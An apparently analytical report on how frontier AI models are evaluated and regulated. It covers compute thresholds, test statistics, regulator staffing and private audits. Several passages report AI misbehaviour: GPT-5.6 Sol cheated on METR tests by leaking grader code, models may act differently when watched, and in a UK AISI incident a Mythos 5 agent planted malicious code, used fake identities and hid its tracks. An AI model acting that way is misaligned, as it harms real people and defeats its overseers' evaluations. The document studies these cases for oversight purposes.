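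Training compute also excludes the computation used to run a model. A company can have a model write many answers to the same question and let a second model pick the best. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds in a mathematical analysis that this can improve results more than extra training if the second model judges well and the task is fairly easy. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. A model below a training-compute threshold may therefore perform like one above it for a customer willing to pay for more computation.

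Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For the model in the example above, that would be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the amount at which a new model is presumed risky. The overview also lists a fixed threshold for the most capable models, a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is one-sixth as high. To choose between the two thresholds, an inspector would need to know how much compute went into the original, which its developer may never have published.

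The EU's threshold may miss a capable distilled model and catch a model that is no longer remarkable. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. The Commission can revise the threshold. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but to do so sensibly it needs evidence of what the model can do.

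### What can the model do?

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability being tested or because the tester did not bring that ability out. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. It includes finding good instructions, giving the model suitable software tools, and allowing it enough time and attempts. If the tester does this badly, the model looks safer than it is.

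A model's safeguards can also hide what it is able to do. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of helping. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers get a more reliable upper limit on a model's abilities if they can train it further on their own examples, which is known as fine-tuning. They also point out that the software around a model can change its performance a great deal, even when the model itself doesn't change.

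A test can also miss an ability if the model gets too few attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time, and ten will all fail 35% of the time. In its cyber tests, UK AISI averaged about ten runs for older models and five for newer ones, up to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. With so few runs, an average over many tasks can still give a fair picture of a model's usual performance, but it is weaker evidence that the model can't do one particular dangerous thing, especially if an attacker could keep trying.

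Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR faced this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It used more than 100 coding tasks, ranging from a few minutes' work to a full day's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

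Sol cheated on many of METR's test tasks. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. Sol sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it, and in one task it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's estimate of Sol's ability depended on how it scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

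| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three estimates come from the same test, yet the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. Sol would fall below that threshold under METR's usual method and above it under either of the others. A regulator that had not chosen a scoring rule in advance would struggle to defend its finding in court.

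How a regulator should score cheating on a test depends on the danger in question. Counting it as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure how well a model writes software within the rules. For a norm about cyberattacks or loss of control, finding a way around restrictions is part of the dangerous ability, so scoring it as failure could hide the ability the regulator is looking for. But counting all cheating as success would credit the model with long programming tasks it never did.

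METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Even so, it concluded from other test scores shared by OpenAI and from the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion seems reasonable, but a regulator that adopted it would be relying partly on the developer's numbers. METR warned the public not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight, because it worked under a confidentiality agreement.

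Even less troublesome evaluations can give imprecise results. METR earlier estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, for example by hiding an ability or acting more cautiously than in ordinary use. METR saw Sol reasoning about its test environment. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo, another evaluator, had a similar worry about the low rates of deception it measured in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

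A clean test result is hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that a traditional pre-release test can't establish whether it has, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

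### How rare a failure can testing rule out?

Some dangerous behaviour is rare, so an inspector needs to know how much a series of clean tests can prove. Suppose a model fails on each run with probability p, and the runs are independent of one another. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude a failure rate with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough runs that a model with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives roughly

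p = 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can exclude only failure rates above about 1%. If one of the 300 runs fails, the tester can exclude only rates above about 1.6%. Excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may still be too high. If customers ran the model 10 million times a day, it would fail about 1,000 times. Whether that is tolerable depends on how serious the failure is, since a successful attack on a hospital calls for a much stricter standard than a rude answer.

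A government could afford thirty thousand runs, at least once. At 2.5 million tokens per run and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost $750,000. But each kind of dangerous behaviour may need its own test, and a new version of the model may need all of them again. A person or program also has to check the results for failures. If that check misses one failure in five, 300 runs with no detected failures rule out only failure rates above 1.25%.

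The rule of three also assumes that the test resembles real use. A model might fail only when a customer gives it an unusual tool, or after it has worked on a problem for several days. If the test never includes those conditions, more runs will not reveal the failure.

Serious failures can be rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs (The Hacker News, 2026) and found three breaches. If each breach came from one run, the failure rate was about 1 in 47,000, and a tester who made 30,000 similar runs would have had a slightly better than even chance of seeing no breach. This rate is only a rough guide because the runs varied in their tasks and settings.

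A regulator can use the same arithmetic to check a developer's claims without running the model. If a company claims that its model fails less than once in 10,000 runs, 300 tests without a failure are not enough to support the claim.

### What happened inside the company before release?

Many norms concern conduct that an outsider could not detect by testing the finished model. For example, an inspector needs dated records to check whether a company paused training when it had promised to.

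| Norm | Records an inspector would need |
|---|---|
| Pause training if safeguards fall short | Training logs, saved versions of the model, and the dates and results of safety tests |
| Test a model before staff use it | Logs of which employees and automated agents used the model, and when |
| Protect the model's weights from theft | Lists of who can copy the weights, and alerts about unusual data transfers |
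| Report serious incidents | Transcripts of what agents did, security alerts and internal incident reports |

The company holds these records but may not have examined them. OpenAI missed its own agents' attack on Hugging Face for a week, according to sources cited in iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026). Anthropic's earliest breaches took place in April, but it discovered them only when it searched its old test runs in the summer. If an inspector had asked Anthropic in June whether its models had attacked anyone, the company could have honestly said no and been wrong. An inspector therefore must be able to search the raw records and recognize an attack in them.

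Outside evaluators usually get much less than this. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access to a model:

| Access | What evaluators can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning | They can try only a tiny share of possible requests, and may miss hidden behaviour |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tune the model on their own data and see some internal values, such as the probability of each next token | They may learn commercially valuable details of the model's design |
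| White-box | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings in full | It carries the greatest risk of leaks or theft |

Deeper access to a model can help with the problems described above. Evaluators who can see the probabilities behind an answer need fewer runs to estimate how often the model would give it. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that the model normally conceals or refuses to use. Evaluators may also find signs in the model's internal activity that it is deliberately underperforming.

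The evidence for giving outside evaluators full access to a model comes mostly from models whose weights anyone can download. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried full access on a closed model. The same methods would plausibly work on the leading closed models, but nobody had publicly shown how well. Even with full access to the weights, an inspector would need emails, test reports and logs to find out when the company learned of a problem.

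Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator might leak trade secrets or misuse a version of the model with its safeguards removed, and supervising a long evaluation takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, letting evaluators work through a controlled connection or on site, and recording what the evaluators do. Inspectors in other industries already work under similar restrictions. Charnock and colleagues consider grey-box access, along with substantial information about the developer's own tests, "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

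Time is often the tighter limit on outside evaluators. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. Giving them more documents helps little if they have no time to read them. Practice may have improved since these evaluations, as both models came out in 2025, before the Commission could enforce the AI Act, and companies do not publish everything about the access they give.

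The Commission can now insist on more, and some developers say they want closer scrutiny. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for third-party evaluators in September, although Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what Amodei proposed was already EU law.

### What UK AISI found in 122 test runs

Unusually good access to AI models helped UK AISI discover unexpected behaviour in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an AI agent tries to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. It did 122 runs across seven models. To see the models' full ability, it gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous requests and that ordinary customers cannot turn off.

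In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific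 instructions to do so.

AISI could reconstruct all this because it ran the tests on its own systems and kept the transcripts. Its staff searched the transcripts with software and then read the suspicious parts themselves. A customer who saw only the agent's final answer might have learned whether it had solved the challenge, but nothing about the fake identities.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation live. It discovered the behaviour on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Within an hour of the alert, AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines. It has since promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and plans to have METR review the incident independently.

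The counts are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would happen elsewhere. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, but with so few runs, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%. Sol did so in 1 of 35 runs, which gives an interval of under 1% to about 15%. Even pooled, the other models' 44 clean runs rule out only rates above about 7%.

Those ranges are probably too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so counting them as separate failures would exaggerate the evidence.

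The design of the test also encouraged the behaviour. In several runs, AISI set up the task incorrectly, which led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloading tools. These mistakes do not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents did the same when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI wrote in its technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that it is uncertain whether the agents understood that their targets were real.

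AISI's findings are good evidence of what Mythos 5 can do with its filters off, but they do not establish that Anthropic broke a norm. To establish that, an inspector would have to know what Anthropic's own tests found before release, what its safety framework required in response, and what the company then did. AISI cannot compel Anthropic to hand over those records or change the model. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied likewise lacked the power to act on its findings.

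## Staff, money and independence of AI regulators

The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom each employ specialists to test frontier models. Only the EU's AI Office, of the three, can punish developers, but just a few dozen of its staff work on the most capable models. UK AISI has far more technical staff, and almost six times as much money as the US body, CAISI. The figures below come from different dates, so the comparison is rough.

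| | EU AI Office | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | About 145 (summer 2026) | Less than a third of UK AISI's (July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Technical or safety staff | 38 in the AI safety unit (summer 2026) | – | About 90 technical staff (August 2025) |
| Money | €46.5 million (reported in autumn 2025) | About $15 million (fiscal year 2026) | £100 million at its start in 2023; almost six times CAISI's funding (July 2026) |
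| Pay | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed (autumn 2025) | About $195,000, assumed for a technical post (May 2026) | Above usual civil service pay (autumn 2025) |

A Commission official gave the AI Office's staff numbers to Soares. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* is the source for the British staff numbers, the European pay and the sums of £100 million and €46.5 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares the British and American institutes. If UK AISI still had about 250 people in July 2026, CAISI had at most about 80.

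### How many people enforce the AI Act

Reports from 2026 put the staff of the AI Office's safety unit, which supervises the most capable models, at between 36 and just over 40. The Next Web reported 36 on 28 July. In the same week, tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico, gave 37, and the official told Soares it was 38. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) says the New York Times put it at about 40 in late September. These counts are probably of the same team on different days.

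An earlier figure is higher by a handful of people. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament, some time before August, that the unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. Some may have left by July, or she may have included people whom the other counts left out.

Another 34 people work in the regulation and compliance unit. This brings the two enforcement units to 72 people, close to the 71 reported in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The other half of the AI Office does work such as supporting research and coordinating policy.

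The Commission wants more staff for enforcement. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported a plan to hire 53 people. By the following summer the number was 38, and on 31 July AP described them as additional staff who would begin monitoring companies. AP's description seems premature, because Soares calls the 38 posts a proposal and Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 positions to become available in the two units during 2027. If the Commission fills 38, the AI Office will have about 183 staff, 110 of them in the enforcement units.

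The AI Office has grown slowly, but it has reached its original target. Euronews (2024) reported that in February 2024 the Commission expected to need about 100 people and told governments not to count on extra money in the EU's budget through 2027. By May the target was 140, according to Eunews (2024). The office had about 85 staff that December and passed 140 in 2026. The present shortage therefore comes mostly from a low target, which the Commission set two years before AI agents began breaking out of their test environments.

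### Where the figure of 160 comes from

Campaigners say the AI Office needs 160 supervisory staff by 2030. In May 2026, Christoph traced this figure to the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models. In September, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) attributed the same figure to an open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts. The letter probably repeats Pour Demain's number, so it adds support for the recommendation but no new evidence. Neither Christoph nor AI Founders explains how many models or investigations the 160 people would handle.

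Other estimates are of a similar size but count different things. Transformer also gives a figure of 160 staff, but for the whole AI Office, which had 125 employees in autumn 2025 and planned to hire 35 more. Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament, asked in *Getting serious about AI rules* for more than 200 people to implement the Act within a year.

A rough calculation can test whether such staff numbers are reasonable. Suppose developers release 30 of the most capable models a year, and the AI Office wants to test each for the four main systemic risks: biological and similar attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and mass manipulation. It assigns three testers to each risk for 20 working days, the code of practice's usual minimum. Each model then takes 12 testers × 20 days = 240 days of work, and all 30 take 7,200. At 200 working days a year, the office would need 36 full-time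 testers, almost the entire safety unit. If each test took 40 days, it would need 72, as many people as both enforcement units have now. These testers would have no time to read incident reports, question companies or prepare a legal case.

If only 12 people in the unit were free to run tests, they could cover ten of the 30 models. Even if their tests exposed half of the breaches in those models, a developer would face only about a 17% chance of detection through testing. In the earlier example, the largest EU fine would deter an early release only if that chance were at least 28%. Tips from whistleblowers would raise the chance of detection. The AI Office can also choose its ten models carefully. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who thinks only about 35 people work on enforcement, told Soares that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

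### What CAISI's budget can buy

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026. Congress appropriated up to $10 million, and about $5 million was a two-year loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in May 2026 that the centre would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and set baseline standards, and $84 million a year to carry out all the tasks the Trump administration had given it.

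The estimate starts from people. The institute assumes a salary of $195,200 for a technical post, the top of the general federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs, which gives about $350,000. It then works out how many people each task needs, in four groups:

- $3.5 million to bring frontier AI expertise into government
- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards
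- $13.7 million to monitor the field and run evaluations
- $10.2 million to share findings, shape international standards and work with industry

These come to $52 million, enough for about 149 posts. The institute adds one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, then 10% for other overheads. To that total it adds 10% for outside contracts and 8% for computing. With one support worker for every six technical staff, the result is about $79 million, slightly below the institute's figure of "up to $84M".

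The same assumptions show how many people each budget would pay for.

| Yearly budget | Posts if all of it goes on staff | Posts after overheads, contracts and computing |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million (available in 2026) | 43 | 33 |
| $20 million (ceiling for a House bill) | 57 | 44 |
| $26 million (limited centre) | 74 | 57 |
| $84 million (equipped centre) | 240 | 185 |

A $15 million budget would provide about $1 million a year for computing. The 30,000 test runs described earlier would cost $750,000, three-quarters of that amount, unless the developer let CAISI run the model free of charge. The institute's estimate also depends on its pay assumption, a flat rate of $350,000 that overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

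Several proposals would raise the budget. The president's request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, was $27 million, just above the limited estimate. His officials drew it up before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks caught much of the government unprepared. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, went through committee in June with $20 million, because House rules barred its sponsors from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Congress must still appropriate any money that a bill authorises.

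None of these sums is large for the US government. The Institute for Progress notes that $84 million is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet, and that the US would spend $850 million a year if its centre received the same share of public spending as the UK's. The shortage therefore reflects the government's priorities, which are shaped partly by rivalry with other countries.

### Why the posts are hard to fill

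Transformer reports that technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, at least eight times the highest salary in the EU AI Office's recent job advertisements. Low taxes on EU staff narrow the gap only slightly. The office's pay scales also leave it little room to offer more to an unusually good candidate.

The AI Office also takes several months to fill a post, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and officials feel pressure to balance nationalities, although the consultant András Baneth doubts that any written rule requires it. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that few European AI specialists are available. Many move to the United States for higher pay or settle in cities such as London and Paris instead of Brussels.

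The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal, while it prepared the code of practice that companies now follow. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an official who had worked on telecoms policy and mobile roaming prices. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant the following autumn. Politis reports that Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, now holds it.

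Governments also recruit from each other. At least two people left the AI Office for UK AISI in 2025, while Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved from UK AISI to the AI Office. The British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, and the government exempted it from much of the usual bureaucracy at its founding. Its work may also appeal more to researchers, since they can study models without having to enforce a law.

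A small public team can still attract very good people. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI. The AI Office's safety unit has recruited from Google, Oxford and RAND. Finding enough such people is difficult, as is keeping them long enough to build up experience within the agency.

### Political control of the experts

More money would not have protected CAISI from the White House, which removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, in April 2026 after four days in the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. In May, the Commerce Department took down without explanation the part of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

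The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the administration had told CAISI that month to stop publishing its evaluations. A week earlier, President Trump had ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. His order lets the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers. The Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that CAISI's published work had exposed security flaws in Chinese models and helped American companies avoid them.

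Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. But if every finding is secret, outside researchers cannot check CAISI's work, and customers, state officials and courts cannot use it. OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, but outsiders cannot tell.

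CAISI had little influence on the government's most forceful action against a developer, the export controls on Anthropic's models in June. It seems to have tested the model days earlier, and its current head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles and the treasury secretary Scott Bessent. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The episode gave developers a reason to build relationships with the president's advisers.

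The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's duties into law, making the centre harder for a president to close or neglect. The bill would not require anyone to act on CAISI's findings. It also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers would prefer a different department because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth, and a finding that delays a profitable product conflicts with that purpose.

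UK AISI has more influence, mostly through personal connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Those connections get its findings to people who can act on them, but a prime minister who lost interest could legally ignore the institute.

The AI Office has a firm legal basis but is part of the Commission, whose members are responsible for Europe's economy as well as for enforcing the Act. According to Uuk, the New York Times found in September that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues were undecided about stepping up regulation because they feared the economic and geopolitical consequences of acting alone. Voss, a member of von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. In May, Voss and four other members of the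 Parliament, from several parties, had warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks.

### Dependence on the companies

A regulator can also lose its independence to the industry it supervises. In regulatory capture, special interests steer public rules or their enforcement to serve themselves instead of the public. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel distinguishes three forms. Companies can offer material rewards, such as campaign donations or a later job. Regulators may come to see company staff as colleagues and care about their good opinion. Or the regulator may depend on the companies for information, which lets them overwhelm it with detail or share only favourable information.

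The third form can occur without corruption, because even an honest official who lacks the time or knowledge to check a company's evidence has to accept or reject it blindly. Boeing is one of von Knebel's examples. US aviation authorities let the company certify much of its own work, which he argues contributed to the crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft.

Bank supervision is a closer precedent for AI. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is their shareholders' money, so that shareholders bear losses before depositors do. In 2004 supervisors from the main financial centres agreed the Basel II standard, which let large banks use their own statistical models to estimate how risky their loans were. The lower the estimate, the less capital a bank needed. For example, a bank with $100 billion in loans might need 8% capital, or $8 billion, under the standard method, but only $4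 billion if it used its own model and estimated that the loans were half as risky.

National supervisors had to approve these models. To reject one, they had to find a flaw in a model that a larger, better-paid team had built from the bank's own data. They later found that different banks' models could give very different results for the same loans. In 2017 they agreed on a floor that prevents a bank's own models from bringing its total measured risk below 72.5% of the standard calculation. With this floor, the bank in the example would need at least $5.8 billion, even if supervisors found nothing wrong with its model.

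AI developers are in a similar position to those banks, since they run most of the tests used to judge how dangerous their models are, and a finding of low risk spares them expensive safeguards. The AI Office can demand the results and run its own tests, but a unit of 38 people will usually have to start from the company's evidence. It also has less chance than a bank supervisor to learn from experience. A supervisor can eventually compare a bank's forecasts with thousands of actual defaults, whereas a forecast that a model won't help anyone cause a catastrophe may go unchecked until it proves wrong. This is an argument for keeping some crude rules that apply whatever the developer's tests show, such as the training-compute threshold, despite its faults.

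### Remedies and their drawbacks

Agencies can borrow experts from industry through secondments, which are temporary postings in government. Singapore exchanges staff with companies, and Canada aims to bring 50 outside leaders into its public service. Secondees may favour a former or future employer, though the evidence von Knebel reviews is mixed. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, while others find that US commissioners who later took industry jobs became friendlier to industry in their last year in office. A temporary ban on joining industry afterwards would reduce the temptation but also make the public job less attractive. When secondees leave, the agency loses their knowledge unless permanent staff have learned from them.

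Higher pay would help agencies keep people. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to use existing exceptions to pay senior researchers more than the general federal scale allows. No plausible public salary will match what the companies offer, but UK AISI has 90 technical staff, which suggests that many researchers will accept less for public work if the difference is tolerable. The stronger objection to raising pay is that governments may bid against each other. If the AI Office and UK AISI both raised their pay, some of the money would just move the same few people between Brussels and London.

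A new expert agency could put scarce specialists in one place, which is part of the case for the federal agency that Ramzanali and Lenhart propose. Poland has tried to build one for the AI Act. According to *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026), the Polish government reasoned that it would be wasteful for every existing regulator to build its own AI team, and that the regulators would compete with each other for staff. But a single agency has to understand uses of AI in fields as different as medicine, finance and policing. The Polish body is also supposed to oversee the digital ministry's policy area independently, but the government put the body's staff and budget under that ministry after the finance ministry objected to the cost of a separate office.

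Agencies can also get expertise or money from outside. The AI Act's scientific panel lets the AI Office consult experts without employing them. Such panels are quick and cheap to set up, but industry can dominate them. An earlier EU expert group on AI had only four ethicists among its 52 members, and it dropped proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. In the United States, the EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including CAISI's. The Institute for Progress favours the idea, but the foundation would make CAISI partly dependent on gifts that AI companies could withdraw. A compulsory levy on developers would avoid that problem if legislators fixed the amount and the agency did not have to please the companies to receive it.

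### National authorities and other countries

EU countries had to name their own AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025. By early 2026 only nine of the 27 had officially done so, and ten more were in the process, according to Króliński. Most are dividing the work among existing regulators, and France plans to involve 14. These authorities supervise most AI systems but not general-purpose models, so their delays do little direct harm to supervision of frontier developers. However, they will recruit from the same small pool of specialists. The EU has also added to the AI Office's work by putting it in charge of systems whose provider also built the underlying model.

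Two surveys suggest that few countries elsewhere are better equipped. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led one of them, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, for the World Internet Conference. It assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Sixteen countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses. Only seven had them on an indicator that combines organisation, resources, willingness to govern and the ability to implement rules, so a low score there could mean a lack of money or a lack of will. A country that publishes more about its work may also score better than one that does the same work quietly.

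Schwab and colleagues examined the rules in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU. As of 30 July 2026, only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law, and four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. More staff would help those governments learn about the models but would give them no rules to enforce against the developers. Engin and colleagues point out that poorer countries often have the opposite problem. They hold formal authority over digital systems but depend on infrastructure they do not control and face companies with far greater technical and legal resources.

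## Delegating inspection to private auditors

A government that can't hire enough specialists can let private firms inspect AI developers. Private auditors can pay salaries closer to industry levels, hire people of almost any nationality and pass their costs on to the developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), which explains a draft federal bill, also describes private organisations as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

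Some tasks must stay with the government even when it uses private auditors. Legislators or officials must decide how much risk is acceptable, because auditors have no mandate to decide this for the public. Only the law can give auditors the right to read a company's files without the company's consent. A public authority must also punish the breaches that auditors find, because private auditors cannot, and neither can most of the public evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues studied.

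Lawmakers and AI companies have enacted, proposed or promised several versions of private inspection.

| Design | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Who sees the findings | What follows a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Developer | Developer | The state and the public, with redactions | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
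| Designated verifiers and registered auditors (California, from 2028 and 2029) | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | Developer | No penalty |
| Licensed verifiers (draft Great American AI Act) | Developer, from those CAISI has licensed | Developer | – | The developer need not follow the recommendations |
| Industry body modelled on FINRA (Hassabis's proposal) | The body runs the tests | Mostly the industry, through the body | The body and the federal agencies it works with | Nothing binding at first; later, no release in the US |
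| Embedded evaluators (Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges) | Developer | Whoever the parties agree on | Whoever the parties agree on | No legal consequence |

### Mandatory audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Advocates had wanted the same requirement in the California and New York laws, but neither final law included it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

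The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether they have followed the Act's rules on safety frameworks, reports about new models and public statements about risk. The requirement to have a safety framework starts on the same day, so the first audit reports may not appear until late 2028.

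The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted documents. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid note-taking or copying. The Act does not mention tests of the model itself, so an auditor who doubted a developer's test results might have no right to repeat the tests.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions, to protect interests such as trade secrets and security, and must describe and justify them. If state officials ask to see the report, the Act guarantees them only a redacted version. It also exempts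 unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some.

An unfavourable audit report does not automatically lead to a penalty for the developer. The attorney general would have to sue the developer, for example for failing to comply with its own framework. The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", which the developer judges when it picks the auditor. It does not require auditors to hold a licence and sets no penalty for careless ones.

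The Illinois law makes violations easier to detect but doesn't make the standard stricter. As in California, the developer writes its own framework and can change it. An auditor could therefore expose a company that secretly skipped a promised test, but the company could avoid this by openly deleting the promise first.

### Designated, registered and licensed verifiers

California approved two laws on private AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether a candidate has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending an organisation that misrepresents its work or has poor cybersecurity.

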